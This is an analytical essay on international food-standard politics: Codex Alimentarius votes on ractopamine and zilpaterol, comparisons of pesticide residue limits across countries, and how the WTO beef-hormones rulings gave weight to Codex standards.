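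At the next session, both sides argued at length, according to the part of the official report reproduced by the University of Reading (2011). Those in favour pointed out that JECFA had reviewed the limits three times, and said that holding them up for reasons other than science would undermine JECFA and set a precedent. They also argued that many countries copied Codex limits into national law, and that ractopamine could help farmers meet a growing demand for food. The United States added that no government would have to permit the drug. A government could simply allow imports and be confident that the meat was safe.

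Opponents had several objections. Many countries did not allow drugs whose only purpose was growth, and their delegations thought Codex should take consumers' concerns into account. The European Union said it could not ignore the doubts of its own food safety agency. China was worried about residues in pig lungs and other offal, which its consumers eat and for which JECFA had proposed no limits. It was prepared to consider adoption once an assessment of these tissues was complete. JECFA's secretariat replied that people generally eat lung in place of muscle meat rather than in addition to it, so the residues did not indicate a health concern.

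China and the European Union together produced 70% of the world's pork, and China also argued that a standard without their support would not be credible.

The United States argued that the European ban was too broad. The American Institute in Taiwan conceded that some of the roughly 40 beta-agonists are not suitable as routine feed additives, but said that no scientific analysis had established that all of them were unsafe under every condition of use.

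At the 2011 session the United States called for a vote on adopting the limits. The 1999 rule allowed this only if efforts to reach consensus had failed, and delegations disagreed about whether they had. Some were ready to adopt the limits but thought a vote would damage them. The chair therefore proposed that members first decide whether to hold the vote, and they had to choose a voting method for that decision. According to Alemanno and Capodieci (2012), in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, members chose a secret ballot by 64 votes to 54, with 6 abstentions. They then decided by 68 votes to 59, with 9 abstentions, not to vote on the limits that year.

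In 2012 Ghana asked for a vote on adopting the limits. The European Union requested a secret ballot, which the European Community's observer had condemned in 1995, and the Codex Commission agreed by 92 votes to 41. Members then voted 68 to 64 to proceed, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with 7 abstentions. The opponents included China, India and Russia as well as European countries, according to a note by the Council of the European Union (2012).

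American cattle producers welcomed the vote as a win for science over politics. But Michael Hansen of Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, said trade concerns were "trumping science", since Codex had previously avoided adopting standards on which scientists disagreed.

European governments wanted to change the rules. The draft conclusions in the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) suggested that Codex should stop work early, or not begin it, when members clearly could not reach consensus. Some governments also wanted to require a large majority for any standard put to a vote. The drawback of the first proposal is that a group of countries could prevent JECFA from ever examining a substance by announcing in advance that it would never agree.

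### Zilpaterol: agreement on the science, but not on the standard

The European Union had already tried something similar with zilpaterol. When the drug came up for JECFA's priority list, the EU and others opposed an assessment, arguing that they would block consensus on any limits that followed, so the work would waste time and money. The United States replied that it was wrong to judge a substance before the experts had assessed it. FAO's legal counsel advised that substances meeting the criteria had always gone on the list, and in 2012 the Commission added zilpaterol.

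Ten years later, in November 2022, the chair of the veterinary drugs committee told the Commission that members had reached consensus on the risk assessment, according to the University of Reading (2022). The Commission voted to adopt the limits at step 5. In a second vote, it refused to change its rules for the session to let the limits go straight to step 8. This gave members another year to look for a compromise.

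The Commission's chair, Steve Wearne, and his vice-chairs consulted nearly 90 members during that year. According to Leprêtre, members at the November 2023 session agreed almost unanimously that JECFA's assessment was sound, although Thailand and a few others had one reservation, that JECFA had considered too few of the tissues their people eat. The proposed limits for cattle were 0.5 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 3.3 in kidney and 3.5 in liver, but the main argument was not about these figures.

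At the last moment the United Kingdom, with China's support, proposed a footnote saying that trade in meat from treated cattle would "only be on the basis of mutual agreement between the countries concerned". Some members thought this might still make consensus possible. Others feared it would create a second-class standard, or saw no point in it because all trade depends on mutual agreement. The legal offices of FAO and WHO had generally advised against such notes.

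The footnote failed, and the Commission voted 86 to 51, with 11 abstentions, to advance the limits to step 8. It then adopted them by 88 to 49, again with 11 abstentions.

China called the outcome a "failure of Codex", the second it had witnessed, and said voting had undermined the principle of consensus, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*. Russia said it deeply regretted the lack of consensus. The European Union said it would not accept meat from animals given growth promoters, and the United Kingdom noted that its national law prohibited the drug. The United States welcomed the decision.

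Some countries that ban zilpaterol did not oppose the limits. Indonesia, for example, accepted them. Several developing countries said that because they did not permit the drug, they wanted a Codex limit to check imported meat against. A limit gives some protection to governments without their own toxicologists, which might otherwise have no protection.

### May Codex consider anything besides health science?

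In 1991 the European Community did not challenge JECFA's findings, and in 2023 almost nobody did. Better risk assessment could not have settled either dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what else a food standard should take into account.

The exporters' case is that a residue limit is meant to keep the residue in meat safe, and that safety doesn't depend on how the animal was treated or whether anyone needs cheaper beef. Governments will also never agree on whether a product is needed. If Codex had to decide that, a country could block any new product that competed with its own farmers, and no evidence could distinguish a sincere objection from a protectionist one. A shared scientific test at least gives a small exporter something to appeal to.

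Codex leaves risk management to governments, and the opponents argue that governments would have little to do except approve JECFA's figures if they could consider only health science. They also argue that growth promoters, unlike medicines, don't help sick animals, so it is reasonable to accept less risk, or less uncertainty, for leaner meat than for a treatment.

The exporters' assurance that every country could keep its ban was also less reassuring after 1995, because trading partners could now ask for a justification. Blocking a standard did not fully protect a ban either. The report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission's 1997 session records the WTO's representative explaining that governments could face the same request even where no Codex text existed.

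The exporters seem to have the better argument about what belongs in a residue limit. Their position is weaker when they use the limit to challenge a ban that rests partly on other grounds. They have kept those grounds out of the standard, and can then cite it as the test of whether the ban is justified.

Codex's own rules tend to favour the exporters. The second Statement of Principle allows for other legitimate factors, but only those relevant to health protection and fair trade, and neither consumer preference nor animal welfare fits easily into either category. In 2001 the Commission added criteria that restricted these factors further. According to the Procedural Manual, they must not affect the scientific basis of a decision, and Codex should take into account only those that members can accept worldwide (or across a region, for a regional standard). Committees must also document how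 they used them. The worldwide test is very hard for an objector to pass, because countries that do not share a concern must agree that it should count.

In return, the fourth statement gives the objector the right to abstain from acceptance. In 1995 this had a fairly clear meaning, because Codex had a formal procedure for governments to notify the secretariat of the standards they accepted. Few governments used it. Before the 1991 session, the secretariat's summary of acceptances of food standards drew on replies from only five of the 138 members. Codex abolished the procedure in 2005 but kept the phrase, and in 2023 members were still complaining that they did not know what "abstention from acceptance" meant or how it differed from a reservation. The United Kingdom nevertheless said that it would abstain from accepting the zilpaterol limits.

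A sub-committee has drafted guidance, with a flow chart, to help chairs when members agree on the science but differ over other factors. The sub-committee was not allowed to change the Statements. Members could not agree whether to offer footnotes like the British one as an option. In 2023 the Commission paused work on finalising the guidance until chairs had more experience with the draft, which they may use in the meantime.

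### Majorities instead of weak compromises

Codex adopted the limits for the growth promoters ractopamine and zilpaterol at the levels that JECFA had recommended. Negotiators did not dilute them until the last objector gave in, which is a common fear about international standards. The ractopamine limit for muscle, 10 micrograms per kilogram, was stricter than the law in the United States, the drug's main supporter, which allowed 30 in beef and 50 in pork.

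Members had little room to bargain over the numbers, because exporters needed a limit that meat from treated animals could meet, while countries with a ban wanted no such meat at all. Members argued instead about delay, voting procedure and the legal effect of the text before deciding by majority vote.

The losing side did not apply the standard. After the ractopamine vote, the draft European conclusions supported keeping the ban and asked for tighter controls to ensure that countries using the drug kept a separate, ractopamine-free production chain for meat bound for the EU. According to 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), the European Commission argued that standards must be universally accepted to apply universally. China also opposed the standard, so the two largest pork markets did not apply it.

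Smaller markets may have been easier to influence. Alemanno and Capodieci note that on 15 August 2012, less than six weeks after the vote, Taiwan announced allowable levels of ractopamine in imported beef. The timing suggests that the Codex decision helped but does not prove it, since exporters had been pressing for access for years.

A stricter voting rule would have kept Codex from adopting standards that major markets reject, but it would have left these drugs without a Codex standard. The beef hormones won 53% of the votes cast, ractopamine 51% and zilpaterol 64%. All three votes would have failed under a two-thirds rule, and the draft standards would presumably have stayed at step 8, like the one for somatotropin.

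### How rare these votes are

The Codex Commission had voted on whether to adopt a text at least four times before the ractopamine decision. It voted on hormone limits in 1991 and again in 1995, and in 1997 it adopted the mineral water standard by vote and a set of guidelines by 46 votes to 16. Including votes on adjournment and procedure would make the count higher. All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012) reports that the head of the American Feed Industry Association called the ractopamine decision only the third vote in Codex's 49 years, which is too low.

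Even so, votes are very rare relative to the volume of work. The ractopamine limits were eight numbers, for four tissues in two species. At the same session the Commission adopted more than 270 limits for 19 pesticides and more than 150 food additive provisions. The next year it approved several hundred more additive provisions and pesticide limits, according to USDA's *36th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2013). In 2023 the zilpaterol standard was the only one that went to a vote, and the Commission adopted everything else that was up for final adoption.

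But counting votes understates how often members disagree. The dispute over somatotropin is one of the longest in Codex, yet there has never been a vote on adoption. At the 2023 session, the European Union objected to some pesticide limits, partly because of concerns about pollinators and persistent chemicals in the environment. These concerns also go beyond residues in food, but the EU entered reservations and let the limits pass.

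## Do Codex limits settle at the weakest level members will accept?

Codex rarely votes and adopts nearly all of its limits by consensus. This raises the worry that its limits can be no stricter than the most reluctant government will tolerate. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal stated the idea in his 1980 book on north-east Atlantic fisheries, *The Politics of International Fisheries Management*. According to his "law of the least ambitious program", if a measure needs the agreement of every significant party, and the parties judge it purely on its own merits, they will go only as far as the least enthusiastic of them will accept.

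The law does not apply where a majority can decide, or where other parties can secure a reluctant government's agreement by offering something in return, such as aid or a concession on another issue.

A weak agreement can also become stronger later. The usual example is the agreement to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 did not require any country to make less of the chemicals that damage ozone. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the most important ones, CFCs, by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them altogether. The convention had given them regular meetings and a shared scientific process for considering new evidence. But many other weak agreements have stayed weak, and ozone was a favourable case because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and were able to develop substitutes.

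The political scientist David Vogel described a different route to strict rules in *Trading Up* (1995). Foreign producers have to meet a large, strict market's rules to sell there. Once they have paid to comply, they have less reason to oppose similar rules at home, and may even favour them, because their domestic competitors would then face the same costs. Vogel called this the "California effect" because other American states and Congress have often followed California's limits on car emissions. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for the American market later supported tighter limits in Europe.

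It is less clear that this works for food. A carmaker saves money by building one model for every market, but a meat exporter can keep separate herds for different markets. The European Union expected countries that used ractopamine to do this.

### A model with five countries

Purely as an illustration, suppose five countries will tolerate risks of up to 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 units from some product, and each votes only according to its own tolerance.

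If the standard is a floor, no country may allow more risk than the agreed level. The country that tolerates 40 will reject any lower figure, because it would have to tighten its law. The others can accept 40, because they can still be stricter. A unanimity rule therefore sets the floor at 40, which requires no country to change its law. Under majority voting, the three strictest countries can set the floor at 10.

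If the standard is a ceiling, no country may turn away a product whose risk is at or below the agreed level. The strictest country will veto any ceiling above 2. A ceiling of 2 could pass, but it would not help exporters because all five countries already admit products that safe, so deadlock is likely. Under majority voting, the three most tolerant countries can set the ceiling at 10.

| Votes needed | Tightest floor that can pass | Highest ceiling that can pass |
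|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 of 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 of 5 | 40 | 2 |

The middle row shows what a two-thirds rule would require. Requiring more votes weakens a standard that sets a floor on safety, but it protects strict countries from a standard that sets a ceiling on how strict they can be. Whether a higher voting threshold is good for safety therefore depends on which kind of standard members are voting on.

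Codex limits are closer to ceilings on how strict national limits can be, because a lax country can ignore them while exporters can use them to challenge stricter national limits. The model therefore predicts that objections will come mainly from strict countries, which fits the growth-promoter disputes. It also suggests that a lax country loses little by accepting a strict Codex limit, unless it exports the food and fears that importers will use the limit to restrict its exports.

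The model leaves out the experts, though. For pesticides, Codex delegates receive a proposed limit from JMPR and usually adopt it, delay it or send it back for another look, rather than each bringing a number and bargaining.

### American and Codex limits in 1991

If Codex limits were floors that every member had to accept, no member would have a weaker limit than Codex. We can check this for one large member, the United States, because GAO's *International Food Safety* (1991) compares American and Codex pesticide limits. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, made the comparison at the request of the Senate's agriculture committee.

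GAO split Codex's limits for groups of crops into limits for single crops, which gave 3,336 combinations of a pesticide and a food. It could compare only 1,267 of them (38%) with American limits. About half of the rest had no American limit, and for the other half, Codex and the United States defined the residue or the food differently.

| Limits compared | Number | US lower | Same | Codex lower |
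|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comparable limits | 1,267 | 19% | 47% | 34% |
| 20 major traded crops | 353 | about 20% | about 43% | 37% |
| Pesticides that probably cause cancer | 139 | 55% | 18% | 27% |

The prediction fails because Codex had a stricter limit than the United States in a third of the comparable cases, even though the United States was one of its most influential members and the world's largest exporter of farm products. Presumably the US government could let these limits pass because they did not bind it. Most of the differences were also modest. One limit was more than ten times the other in only 8% of cases, and each system was the stricter one in half of those.

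A lower limit did not always reflect a more cautious policy. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets American limits, was more inclined than JMPR to keep extreme results from field trials, and one extreme result can push a limit up. Limits also depend on how often farmers spray. Lettuce growers in California could use the insecticide permethrin six to eight times a season, while growers in parts of Europe could reportedly use it only once or twice. A limit that covers the Californian practice has to be higher, however toxic the regulator thinks permethrin is.

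The acceptable daily intake (ADI) is a better measure of caution because it does not depend on farming. GAO found 78 pesticides with an ADI in both the American and Codex systems. The American ADI was lower for a majority of them, including 18% for which it was at least ten times lower, and higher for only about a sixth.

The results for probable carcinogens support the same conclusion. EPA assumed that any dose of such a pesticide carried some risk, estimated the chance of cancer, and under certain conditions accepted a risk of one in a million. JMPR treated carcinogens much like other toxic substances, looking for a dose with no effect and sometimes applying a larger safety factor.

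Codex limits therefore rested on less cautious toxicology than American ones, particularly for cancer. JMPR chooses its own methods and sets its own ADIs, so this gap existed before any delegation had seen a proposed limit, and it does not necessarily show that reluctant governments bargained Codex down. JMPR also relied on data that companies chose to submit, whereas EPA could require manufacturers to supply data.

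GAO also listed its results for each pesticide, and the list shows how uneven the differences were. It contains more pairs than the headline figures, apparently because it includes some with mismatched definitions.

| Pesticide | Foods with lower US limit | Same | Foods with lower Codex limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diquat | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Heptachlor | 39 | 7 | 2 |
| Endosulfan | 5 | 38 | 1 |
| Malathion | 5 | 21 | 39 |
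| Parathion | 4 | 3 | 63 |

Codex had adopted limits for only 119 pesticides, so many of the 1,267 comparisons involve the same pesticide. A single difference of approach to parathion could count 63 times in the percentages. The comparisons are therefore much weaker evidence than 1,267 independent ones would be.

GAO estimated how much of a pesticide an average American would eat if every food contained as much as the limits allowed. For the weedkiller diquat, it was 31% of the American ADI under American limits and 94% under Codex limits. For the insecticide malathion, it was 493% under American limits and 268% under Codex limits. People were unlikely to be eating that much malathion, since actual residues are usually well below the limits. But many of the American malathion limits were decades old and predated EPA's present data requirements, which suggests that a national limit can be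 weak simply because no one has reviewed it for a long time.

American officials who read GAO's draft worried that readers would conclude that one system protected health better than the other. Their concern was reasonable, because one system looks more protective when judged by residue limits and the other when judged by ADIs.

### Rice in 19 markets

Nearly thirty years later, FAO's *Understanding international harmonization of pesticide maximum residue limits with Codex standards* (2020) compared Codex's 82 limits for rice with those of 19 markets, counting the European Union as one. An earlier FAO study had found unusually little agreement on rice, so the results probably overstate how far countries depart from Codex limits for food in general.

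Ten of the markets mostly follow Codex. Bangladesh, Myanmar and the United Arab Emirates matched it on all 82 limits, and Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Viet Nam matched it on at least 55. China matched it on 36, and the other eight markets on fewer than a quarter of the limits.

Rich countries were often stricter than Codex, but wealth does not explain the whole pattern. India, Iran and the Philippines were also among the eight countries that rarely matched Codex. The Philippines matched it on only six limits and was stricter on 71, more than the European Union was.

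Much of the explanation is how countries treat residues for which they have set no limit. Some use the Codex limit, while others apply a very low default or allow no residue at all. The table shows how seven large markets compared with Codex before and after FAO took these rules into account.

| Market | Own limit stricter than Codex | Same | Own limit weaker | No own limit | Stricter once defaults apply |
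|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 29 | 15 | 14 | 24 | 53 |
| Canada | 11 | 9 | 11 | 51 | 37 |
| China | 13 | 36 | 8 | 25 | 38 |
| European Union | 10 | 5 | 4 | 63 | 64 |
| India | 8 | 6 | 6 | 62 | 58 |
| Japan | 5 | 8 | 4 | 65 | 60 |
| United States | 11 | 12 | 16 | 43 | 54 |

Across the seven markets, national law was stricter than Codex in 364 cases (the total of the last column). Regulators had chosen a stricter limit in only 87. The other 277, about three-quarters, came from defaults. The default is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram in the European Union, India and Japan, and 0.1 in Canada. Australia and the United States allow no residue. FAO could not confirm China's rule and assumed it was the same.

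A default often means only that nobody has applied for a limit. It is not a finding that a higher residue would be dangerous. Exporters can apply for a limit, but a decision may take up to six years, and small exporting countries may lack the money or expertise to apply. Until a limit is set, the default is as much of an obstacle to a shipment as one a regulator had carefully worked out.

Some of the gaps come from the way countries classify rice. Codex has separate limits for rice with its husk, husked rice and polished rice, whereas the European Union sets nearly all of its limits for husked rice. The EU had its own figure for all 18 of Codex's husked-rice limits but for only one of the other 64. Unlike GAO, FAO did not check whether the two sides defined each residue in the same way, so some limits with the same number may not be equivalent.

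The fairest comparison is probably between limits that both sides had set deliberately. Among these, Codex was weaker than the European Union on 10 of 19 limits and stricter on 4. It was weaker than the United States on 11 of 39 and stricter on 16. As in 1991, Codex had not settled at the level of its most permissive large member.

### Do strict markets pull others up?

The rice data show some signs of Vogel's effect. Pakistan has no rice limits of its own and applies the lowest of the Codex, European and American figures, so it was stricter than Codex on 21 of the 82 limits and weaker on none. When Codex has no limit, the United Arab Emirates uses European limits and Saudi Arabia uses European or American ones.

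Most of the exporters have not gone this far. FAO calculated an average strictness for 8 importing markets and 12 exporting countries, with China, Indonesia and the United States in both groups. Six of the eight importers were stricter than Codex on average. Half the exporters were stricter and the other half were in line with it. Thailand, one of the largest exporters, matched Codex on 80 of the 82 limits. Thai farmers can meet a European limit on rice they grow for Europe without any change in Thai law.

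FAO also modelled the rice trade between these countries from 2012 to 2018. Markets with strict limits imported more rice, and differences between importers' and exporters' limits reduced trade slightly. FAO warned that strict limits may not have caused the higher imports, since countries that buy a lot of rice may care more about its safety. But there was little sign that strict limits had closed these markets.

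Codex can also lead a strict market to keep looser limits than it otherwise would. When the European Union stops approving a pesticide, it normally cuts the residue limits to the lowest level that laboratories can reliably measure. The European Commission's guidelines make an exception for Codex limits, provided EFSA has recently confirmed they are safe for consumers. Bailleux (2026), in *Deletion of MRLs for substances that are not approved*, a legal opinion for three campaign groups, argues that this exception breaches EU law if the EU rejected the pesticide because of a danger to human health. One argument is that the exception treats European farmers, who cannot use the pesticide, worse than their foreign competitors. Bailleux finds it easier to defend for pesticides the EU rejected on environmental grounds.

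EU law does not require this deference. *Scientific support for preparing an EU position in the 57th session* explains that the EU must consider Codex limits but also maintain its own high level of protection. Whether or not Bailleux is right about the law, imported food may contain more of these pesticides than it could without a Codex limit, although EFSA considers the amount safe. The opinion does not address world trade law, which is the most obvious reason for the exception.

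### What a comparison of limits cannot show

Neither GAO nor FAO measured health outcomes. A lower limit protects consumers only if food would otherwise exceed it, and most food contains far less residue than the limits allow. *Pesticide Residues in Fruits* (Chmielewski, Gworek and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 132,793 samples in the European Union's 2023 monitoring programme, 58% had no measurable residue and 3.7% were above the legal limit. A government could therefore halve many of its limits, and look much stricter in comparisons like these, without changing how much residue people eat.

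Chmielewski and colleagues also provide a newer comparison of European, American and Codex limits, but it uses only examples from citrus fruit. They conclude that American limits tend to be higher than European ones, and that the same shipment can pass under one system and fail under another with no meaningful difference in risk. They also cite an analysis of 114 countries in which nearly 30% of the theoretical maximum intakes were above the ADI. Like GAO's figure for malathion, these intakes are calculated by assuming that food contains as much pesticide as the law allows, so they are a reason to examine the limits but do not show that people are consuming too much pesticide.

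Chmielewski and colleagues report that the type of crop and the pesticide's chemical properties, such as how well it dissolves in water, can explain up to half of the variation between countries' limits, so the differences are not all political.

National law is also an imperfect test of Underdal's idea, which concerns what governments would accept in a negotiation. A government may accept an international limit stricter than its own to please trading partners, or because it plans to tighten its law anyway. It may also reject a limit that matches its own law, for example because it wants to stay free to change that law.

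Comparing existing limits also reveals little about substances for which Codex has no limit. FAO asked ten developing countries which pesticides their rice farmers used most. Very few of these had a Codex limit, and most of those without one had no national limit either. The countries chose what to report, so this is only a rough indication. A country that relies on Codex may be worse off with no limit than with a weak one, because without a limit its inspectors have nothing to check the food against.

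The shortage is largely a lack of capacity. FAO says JMPR receives far more requests to evaluate pesticides than it can handle. The backlog of periodic reviews is part of the same problem. Only four of the 38 substances JMPR assessed in 2025 were under periodic review, according to *Scientific support for preparing an EU position in the 57th session*.

### Where the July 2026 session was firm and where it was not

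Codex adopted or updated more than 300 standards at its annual session in July 2026, according to *Australia helps shape new international food standards at Codex meeting* (Australia's Department of Agriculture, 2026). The most prominent text concerned warnings such as "may contain nuts", which food companies use when traces of an allergen could get into a product by accident. Many countries have no common rules for these warnings. Some companies print them on almost everything, which makes it hard for people with allergies to tell which products are risky.

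Under the new guidelines, companies should use an allergen warning only if they have assessed the risk and cannot control it well enough through good practice (Henderson 2026, *Codex Adopts Internationally Harmonized Precautionary Allergen Labeling at CAC49*). The guidelines include reference doses, which are amounts of an allergen so small that the great majority of allergic people should not react to them. Dividing a reference dose by the portion size gives a concentration that a laboratory can test for. For example, with a hypothetical reference dose of 2 milligrams and a portion of 50 grams, a warning would be appropriate above 40 milligrams per kilogram (2 mg ÷ 0.05 kg).

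Thailand objected to making the reference doses the only criterion. It said this might be impractical, especially for small businesses, and that the available tests were mostly proprietary, were not widely accessible and worked differently in different foods. It feared this would create trade barriers and put warnings on the wrong products. The Commission adopted the guidelines anyway, and Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission (CAC49)* records Thailand's objection as a reservation.

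This is a fairly good counter-example to the law of the least ambitious program. An easy compromise would have been to tell companies to use warnings responsibly, without setting numbers. Expert advice seems to have helped. FAO's *Spirit of cooperation and respect* reports that Codex's labelling committee was able to finish the text after two FAO/WHO expert consultations in 2025 settled questions about gluten and about how to assess risk without exact measurements. Thailand's point about testing is still serious, because a precise number is of limited use to a government that cannot check it. The guidelines are also voluntary, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have so far only begun to discuss using such a system.

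The Commission also tightened some existing limits. After reviewing new consumption estimates, its committee on food additives lowered the permitted levels of one group of emulsifiers in 19 of 54 provisions. In fruit-based desserts, the level fell from 5,000 milligrams per kilogram to 100. Defenders of weak agreements hope for this kind of gradual strengthening. Its effect depends on whether manufacturers were using anything close to the old amount, and the lack of opposition to a fifty-fold cut may mean that few were.

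A year earlier, the Commission had adopted limits for lead of 2.0 milligrams per kilogram in dried herbs and 2.5 in dried bark spices. Egypt, India and Russia entered reservations about both limits, and China about the one for bark spices, according to Leprêtre. Large producers evidently could not stop these limits. But a reservation does not show whether a government thought a limit too strict or too lax, so this is weaker evidence than the allergen case.

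Members that wanted stricter rules also lost some arguments in 2026. Ships often carry edible oil in tanks that previously held something else, and Codex keeps a list of acceptable previous cargoes. The European Union, supported by Colombia, Norway and Switzerland, objected to keeping two food-grade mineral oils on the list because they might contain substances that damage DNA and cause cancer. Both oils stayed on the list. The Commission also adopted guidelines on relaxing food labelling rules in emergencies, although WHO, one of Codex's two parent agencies, wanted more discussion first and thought infant formula should be excluded.

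Codex was most cautious about starting new work. The European Union proposed that it develop general principles for analysing the risks of new foods and new ways of producing food. The proposal would only have produced guidance for national regulators, with no limits for any particular food, but it was one of the most disputed items of the session. Critics said that Codex's existing principles might already be enough and that members should first find out whether there were any gaps. Some feared that importing countries would use the new principles against traditional foods that were merely unfamiliar to them. There was also a demand, as in the disputes over growth hormones, to keep ethical and environmental questions out.

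The Commission did not approve the work and instead set up a group, chaired by the European Union with the United States and five other countries as co-chairs, to review national rules and look for gaps. Earlier in the year, the labelling committee had also declined to begin work on ultra-processed foods, according to the trade magazine Food Safety. WHO is writing its own guideline on these foods, which it expects to publish in 2028.

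Underdal's law fits these cases better than it fits the residue limits. A government that dislikes a number JMPR has proposed has to explain what is wrong with it, but a government that doesn't want work to begin gets what it wants if nothing happens. The group on new foods will report to the next session, probably in July 2027. Even if members then agree to start drafting, the drafting can take another five years.

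## How did trade law harden a voluntary food standard?

Governments fight over Codex texts partly because those texts have counted in trade disputes since 1 January 1995, when the SPS Agreement came into force. This WTO treaty requires a government that restricts food imports on health grounds to have a scientific basis for the restriction. Following Codex is the easiest way to meet that requirement, though the treaty does not oblige any country to adopt a Codex limit.

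### Five clauses

FAO's *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements* reprints the treaty. Its preamble affirms that governments may take measures necessary to protect health, as long as these do not discriminate unjustifiably between countries or disguise a restriction on trade. Five clauses determine how much a Codex standard counts:

- Article 3.1: Members must base their food safety measures on international standards where these exist, unless the agreement provides otherwise. An annex names Codex as the source for additives, residues, contaminants, methods of analysis and hygiene codes.
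- Article 3.2: A measure that conforms to an international standard enjoys a presumption of legality, which a complaining country can try to rebut.
- Article 3.3: A government may set a stricter level of protection than the standard if it has a scientific justification, or if the stricter level follows from the procedures in Article 5.
- Article 5.1: Every measure needs a basis in a risk assessment that is appropriate to the circumstances.
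- Article 5.7: Where the scientific evidence is insufficient, a government may act provisionally on what is known. It must then look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

Article 5.1 requires a risk assessment whether or not Codex has adopted a standard. A government that copies a Codex limit rarely has to produce its own assessment, because JECFA or JMPR has already done one and Article 3.2 protects the resulting limit. If a government wants half the Codex limit, however, it needs an assessment that supports the lower figure.

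The text left several questions open, such as how closely a national rule must follow Codex to be "based on" it, and who has to prove what. The WTO's tribunals first answered them in the dispute over growth hormones.

### The 1997 panel treats Codex as the level to match

The European Union, which the WTO then called the European Communities, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six hormones to promote growth. The United States began the case against the ban in January 1996, and Canada followed later that year. The same three panellists heard both complaints. Codex had standards for five of the hormones but none for the sixth, melengestrol acetate (MGA).

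*EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (WTO, 1997), the panel report on the American complaint, describes those standards. For the synthetic hormone zeranol, JECFA's acceptable daily intake allows a 70 kg person up to 35 micrograms a day. Someone who ate 500 grams of meat a day would reach that amount if the meat contained 70 micrograms per kilogram. Muscle from properly treated cattle contained no more than 0.2 micrograms per kilogram. Codex set the limit for muscle ten times higher, at 2 micrograms per kilogram, so that routine laboratory tests could detect residues at that level.

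Codex set no numerical limit for the three natural hormones. JECFA had judged that residues from proper use were unlikely to be a hazard, and no practical test could distinguish them from the hormones cattle produce naturally.

The EU argued that these standards deserved little weight because Codex had adopted them by only 33 votes to 29, and because most of the work on them predated the SPS Agreement, so members had thought they were negotiating advice. The panel rejected both points. Article 3.1 covers international standards "where they exist", and the agreement does not make a standard's legal weight depend on how many governments voted for it.

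The panel then interpreted the words "based on". Article 3.3 deals with measures that give more protection than measures based on international standards would. The panel inferred that a measure based on a standard must give the same level of protection as that standard. Codex allowed some residues of zeranol from growth promotion and the EU allowed none, so the panel concluded that the EU ban was not based on Codex. The panel also treated stricter protection as an exception to a general duty to follow the standard, so the EU had to prove it qualified for the exception.

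This reading would have made Codex limits close to binding. A country with a stricter limit would have been in breach until it proved otherwise. On paper, a country with a laxer limit would also have been in breach, and it could not have used the exception in Article 3.3, which expressly allows only for higher protection.

### The Appellate Body's reversal

The EU appealed to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing tribunal for appeals, which rejected the panel's reading in January 1998. WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) gives three reasons. First, in ordinary language, one thing can be "based on" another without complying with it, so a national rule can adopt some elements of a Codex standard and leave out others. Second, the negotiators wrote "based on" in some clauses and "conform to" in others, presumably on purpose. Third, the agreement treats harmonisation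 as a goal for the future, whereas the panel's reading would have turned Codex recommendations into "binding norms" immediately. The Appellate Body would not assume that sovereign states had accepted such a heavy obligation without much clearer wording.

The Appellate Body called a government's right to set a stricter level of protection an "autonomous right" rather than an exception. This changed the burden of proof. Even if a country departs from Codex, it has to defend itself only after the complaining country has made a case strong enough to win if unanswered. The Appellate Body thought a special burden on governments that depart from a standard would often "amount to a penalty".

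It also interpreted risk assessment in ways that help governments with strict food rules. An assessment does not have to show that a risk exceeds a minimum size. A government can rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation, and in some cases it can act on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. It can also consider how farmers might misuse a drug.

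The panel had excluded misuse from risk assessment because it considered controlling misuse to be risk management. The Appellate Body replied that the term "risk management" does not appear in the SPS Agreement, and that the relevant risk is the risk in "the real world where people live and work and die". Risk assessment in trade law is therefore broader than in Codex, where JECFA normally assumes that farmers follow the approved conditions of use.

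### Why the ban still failed

The EU lost anyway, because the Appellate Body found that no risk assessment reasonably supported the ban, as Article 5.1 required.

Most of the EU's own evidence suggested that the hormones were safe. In 1982, a scientific group set up by the European Commission concluded that the three natural hormones were harmless when used properly, and asked for more data on the two synthetic ones it examined. JECFA later considered all five safe under good practice. Work by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which the EU also cited, showed that such hormones can cause cancer but did not examine the small residues in meat from treated cattle.

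Dr Lucier, one of the panel's scientific advisers, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens as prescribed. The Appellate Body noted that a risk of one in a million could mean up to 371 cases in the EU, although it counted men as well as women to get that figure. But it did not think the estimate could outweigh the other studies, because Lucier had not researched hormone residues in treated meat.

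The EU's best argument concerned misuse. The studies that found the hormones safe assumed proper use, and Europe had recently seen scandals over black-market veterinary drugs. The Appellate Body accepted that misuse could count as a risk, but found that the EU had not assessed it. One conference paper had proposed a framework for studying the problem without examining what happened on North American farms or at European borders. A European Parliament inquiry had also looked into abuse, but the EU did not give the panel the inquiry's evidence.

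The EU lost on the hormone MGA too, even though Codex had no standard for it, because the EU had no risk assessment for MGA. The United States and Canada had refused to submit their own studies of the hormone, saying they were confidential, and the Appellate Body acknowledged that there was almost no evidence. A government without a risk assessment can therefore lose to opponents who have disclosed very little, whatever the formal burden of proof.

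The Appellate Body also reversed the panel's finding that the EU had breached Article 3.1. So the EU lost because it had no assessment to support its ban, rather than because it had departed from Codex. JECFA's reports weakened its case more than the 1995 Codex vote did.

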